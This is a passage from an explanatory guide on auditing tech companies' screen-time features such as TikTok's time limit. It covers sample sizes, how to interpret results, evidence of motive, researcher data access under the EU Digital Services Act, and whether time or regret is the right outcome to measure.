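| The 10% fall that would have led TikTok to revisit its design | 10.85 | 1,100 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many people. The standard deviation matters just as much. If it were 60 minutes instead of 90, every group in the table would be less than half the size. TikTok could easily assign 113,000 teenagers to a test, but an academic team would struggle to recruit that many.

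An auditor can reduce the sample size the test needs by adjusting for how much each person used the app beforehand. If earlier use correlates at 0.7 with use during the test, the adjustment cuts the required sample by 0.7², or 49%, from 56,500 to about 29,000.

A company can test an opt-in reminder without the 3.9 million users by randomizing only the people who switch it on. It can tell them that the reminder may start later, then activate it at once for a random half and after three months for the rest. Detecting a ten-minute effect among these people takes only about 1,300 per group. Multiplying the result by the adoption rate gives the average reduction in use across all users. This method misses any effect on people who never switch the reminder on, such as a teenager whose parents let them keep the app because they have heard about the reminder.

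Substitution is harder to detect because total phone time varies more than time on one app. With a standard deviation of 150 minutes, the auditor would need about 3,000 people per group to detect a fall of 10.85 minutes in total phone time, and about 157,000 to detect one of 1.5 minutes. So if a feature has a weak effect, an auditor is unlikely to be able to tell whether people spent the saved time on other apps.

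Changes in retention are easier to detect. In the invented app, a rise in monthly retention from 90% to 90.3% would cancel a 1.4% cut in use, and would leave 32.6% of people active in month twelve instead of 31.4%. Detecting that difference takes about 25,000 people per group. A test large enough to detect TikTok's 1.5-minute fall could therefore also detect the retention gain that would cancel it, if the test ran for the full year.

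Small tests can mislead in the company's favour as well as against it. With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error is about eight minutes a day either way, so "no significant change in use" could mean a useful reduction or a worrying increase. The published result should therefore include the margin.

### Reading the results

These invented results come from year-long tests of a reminder. Each figure is a daily average per person assigned, with leavers as zero.

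| Result | Adoption | Minutes per session | Sessions | Minutes in the app | Minutes on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 0% | 10 | 6.0 | 60 | 240 |
| Use falls and stays down | 85% | 9 | 6.0 | 54 | 235 |
| Sessions shorten but return rises | 85% | 8 | 7.8 | 62.4 | 242.4 |
| Almost nobody is reached | 1% | 10 | 6.0 | 59.9 | 239.9 |
| Time moves elsewhere | 85% | 9 | 6.0 | 54 | 240 |

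The claim holds if use falls and the gap between the groups is about as wide in month twelve as in the first month. The auditor should still check why use fell, because a feature can cut total time by irritating people until they quit. Those people have lost the app without gaining any control over their use of it. Comparing the share of people still active in each group would show whether this happened.

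When sessions get shorter but returns to the app increase, a company that reports only session length could announce a 20% drop in that measure while total time rises by 4%. The extra sessions might come from people opening the app more often or from people who would otherwise have deleted it. In the first case, the company could try spacing out the reminders or muting notifications for a while after a break. In the second, it should ask those people whether they are glad they stayed.

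If a feature reaches almost nobody, the result is not evidence of how well it would work for everyone. Rewording the reminder is unlikely to help. The sensible next test is to turn the feature on by default for a random group.

When time moves to another app or screen, the company's claim about its own app is still true. That helps a parent who objects to that app in particular, but not one who wants less screen time overall. Even the five minutes saved in the second row may have gone to a screen other than the phone.

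### Evidence of motive

An audit can find that a feature failed without showing that anyone wanted it to fail. Four kinds of evidence can help establish motive, but each has an innocent explanation that an investigator would need to rule out.

Launch criteria show what staff had to achieve. TikTok's first measure of success for its limit was public trust, but a document might list trust because a communications team wrote it, so it helps to check whether any other document set a target for minutes of use.

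Guardrail thresholds show how much use a company would give up, but they are routine. An auditor can learn much more from a threshold that is stricter than the one the same company applies to, say, a new advertising format.

A rejected default is stronger evidence when someone recorded the reason, as Volichenko says happened with Take a Break. Even then, rejecting a more effective feature does not prove that the managers wanted teenagers to overuse the app. They may have been indifferent, or may have thought the forecast loss was large and the benefit doubtful.

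A company may also weaken a feature later, as Instagram did when it removed the shortest daily limits. Such a change may only be meant to simplify the settings, so an investigator should ask whether staff first estimated its effect on use and whether anyone proposed keeping the short options.

For each item, an auditor can estimate how often it would turn up if the staff sincerely wanted less use, and how often if they were cynical. If 90% of sincere teams and 95% of cynical ones have a guardrail on use, finding one hardly changes the odds. If 10% of sincere teams and 50% of cynical ones would leave a failed feature alone when they had room to strengthen it, finding that they did so multiplies the odds of cynicism by five. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be guesses. Two items that each multiply the odds by five don't multiply them by 25 together if the same executive was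 behind both.

The most persuasive record would show that the same people saw a feature fail, considered a stronger version that stayed within the loss they had agreed to accept, and rejected it to protect use. Kentucky's account of TikTok describes people seeing the failure, but it doesn't show anyone proposing a stronger version or give a reason for leaving the time limit unchanged. An investigator should also say whose intent is in question, since a designer, a manager and a chief executive can want different things from the same reminder.

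### What outsiders can do without company data

Anyone can use test accounts to check how a feature works, and repeating the check every few months would show whether a company has weakened the feature.

Researchers can use donated usage logs to see how real users respond to a feature. They cannot control who gets a company's default, but they can randomly choose which volunteers to help switch on an opt-in feature. If 60% of the helped group use the feature, compared with 5% of the rest, and the helped group's average usage is 5.5 minutes lower, the feature reduces usage by about ten minutes (5.5 ÷ 0.55) for each additional person who uses it. Detecting the 5.5-minute difference takes about 4,200 volunteers per group, or roughly half as many after adjusting for earlier usage.

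Differences between countries may also help. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) reports that the UK government expects Meta's new American protections to reach British users too. If they arrive later in Britain, donated logs from teenagers in both countries would allow a difference-in-differences comparison. Boutopoulou also notes that researchers lost two important sources when Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later. This hurt research on what people post, but neither source recorded how long anyone spent in an app.

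#### Researcher access under Article 40

In principle, the European Union's Digital Services Act offers much better access to data. Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request non-public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research institution, make their results freely available, and study either systemic risks or the measures companies take to reduce them, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). A study of whether TikTok's time limit reduces use should qualify, because the Commission's case treats the time tools as a measure to reduce those risks.

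Researchers have asked for companies' A/B test data in particular, according to notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Those tests would be the most useful records for an audit because the company has already randomly assigned users.

In practice, the route has been slow. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for TikTok data the same day. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the team waited about 80 working days to learn that its application had failed on five of seven points, including proof of independence from commercial interests. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the system, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the failure. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according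 to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). As of 16 September, they had approved none, according to Bruns.

ChatGPT came under the same law on 31 August 2026. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that the Commission classified it as a search engine and gave it four months to comply. From early 2027, researchers may therefore be able to request data on its break reminders, though they might have to explain how a long personal conversation relates to search.

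#### Published reports and court records

The same law requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, introduce a searchable library of these documents. It matches exact words, so a search for "screen time" will miss a passage about "daily limits". The auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning, as FTI Consulting did when it rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But Scott and Jahangir warn that the documents don't address whether companies keep users safe. The documents are most useful for finding out what a company told regulators about a feature, which an outsider can compare with what it told the public.

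Court records have so far been the best source on how weak some features are, including TikTok's 1.5-minute figure and the adoption figures for Take a Break. However, lawyers choose which passages appear, and a settlement can end the release of documents. The Meta trial was due to last through October 2026 but ended in under ten days. Claims by individuals and school districts continue, so more documents may emerge. A full experiment report with dates, group sizes and margins of error would be the most useful, more so than embarrassing chat messages.

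### Whether time is the right outcome

Few people want to use an app less for its own sake. They want to sleep, or to stop doing something they regret. The main argument against judging features by total time is that a feature cutting ten minutes of messages to a grandmother would score as well as one cutting ten minutes of videos at 2 a.m. Research on regret supports this argument.

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) followed 17 American Android users for a week. An app took a screenshot every five seconds, and a language model sorted 34,313 social media screenshots by activity. Each evening, participants reviewed their screenshots and marked the sessions they regretted. They most regretted use that had no purpose, along with viewing recommended posts and comments. When they opened social media to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something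 else more than 60% of the time, and they regretted those sessions slightly more.

Locking a whole app blocks messages as well as recommended videos. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier test in which limits on particular features, such as the feed, reduced passive viewing more than whole-app limits did. An audit that counted only total minutes could miss that advantage.

The time of day may matter too. In *Before You Scroll Again*, a study of 21 people, regret was higher after social media sessions at night, even after accounting for their greater length. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero. A company can measure night-time use from its ordinary logs, and the European Commission already treats such use as a warning sign in minors.

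Still, there are good reasons to keep total time as the main outcome. Longer sessions brought more regret in both studies, so minutes are at least a rough guide to regretted use. Companies can also count minutes for everyone, including people who would never answer a survey. The evidence on regret comes from fewer than 40 people in total, and reviewing hundreds of screenshots of their own scrolling every evening might have caused some of their regret.

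A more serious problem is that a feature can lower regret without changing what people do. A cheerful weekly summary of someone's discoveries might relieve their guilt while they scroll for just as long, and it would pass a test based only on regret. Daily ratings also miss some of what people later regret most. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people regret actions more in the short term and inaction more in the long term. Someone may feel fine about each evening on Instagram but regret five years later that they never learned the piano.

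Auditors also have to decide whose regret should count. A 14-year-old may endorse four hours a day on TikTok while her parents do not. More data won't settle that disagreement, though it could show both sides how much of that time she had planned to spend there.

The main outcome should match the claim that the company wrote down in step 1. If the company promised less use, the main outcome is total time, and a feature that lowers only regret has failed. If it promised more deliberate use, it should measure regretted minutes as well as total time and publish both.

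Surveys should weight answers by time. A person might be happy with nine two-minute sessions and regret one 42-minute session. That person regrets only 10% of their sessions but 70% of their minutes, so a survey that counted sessions equally would understate the problem. The auditor should also ask people about the whole period some months later.
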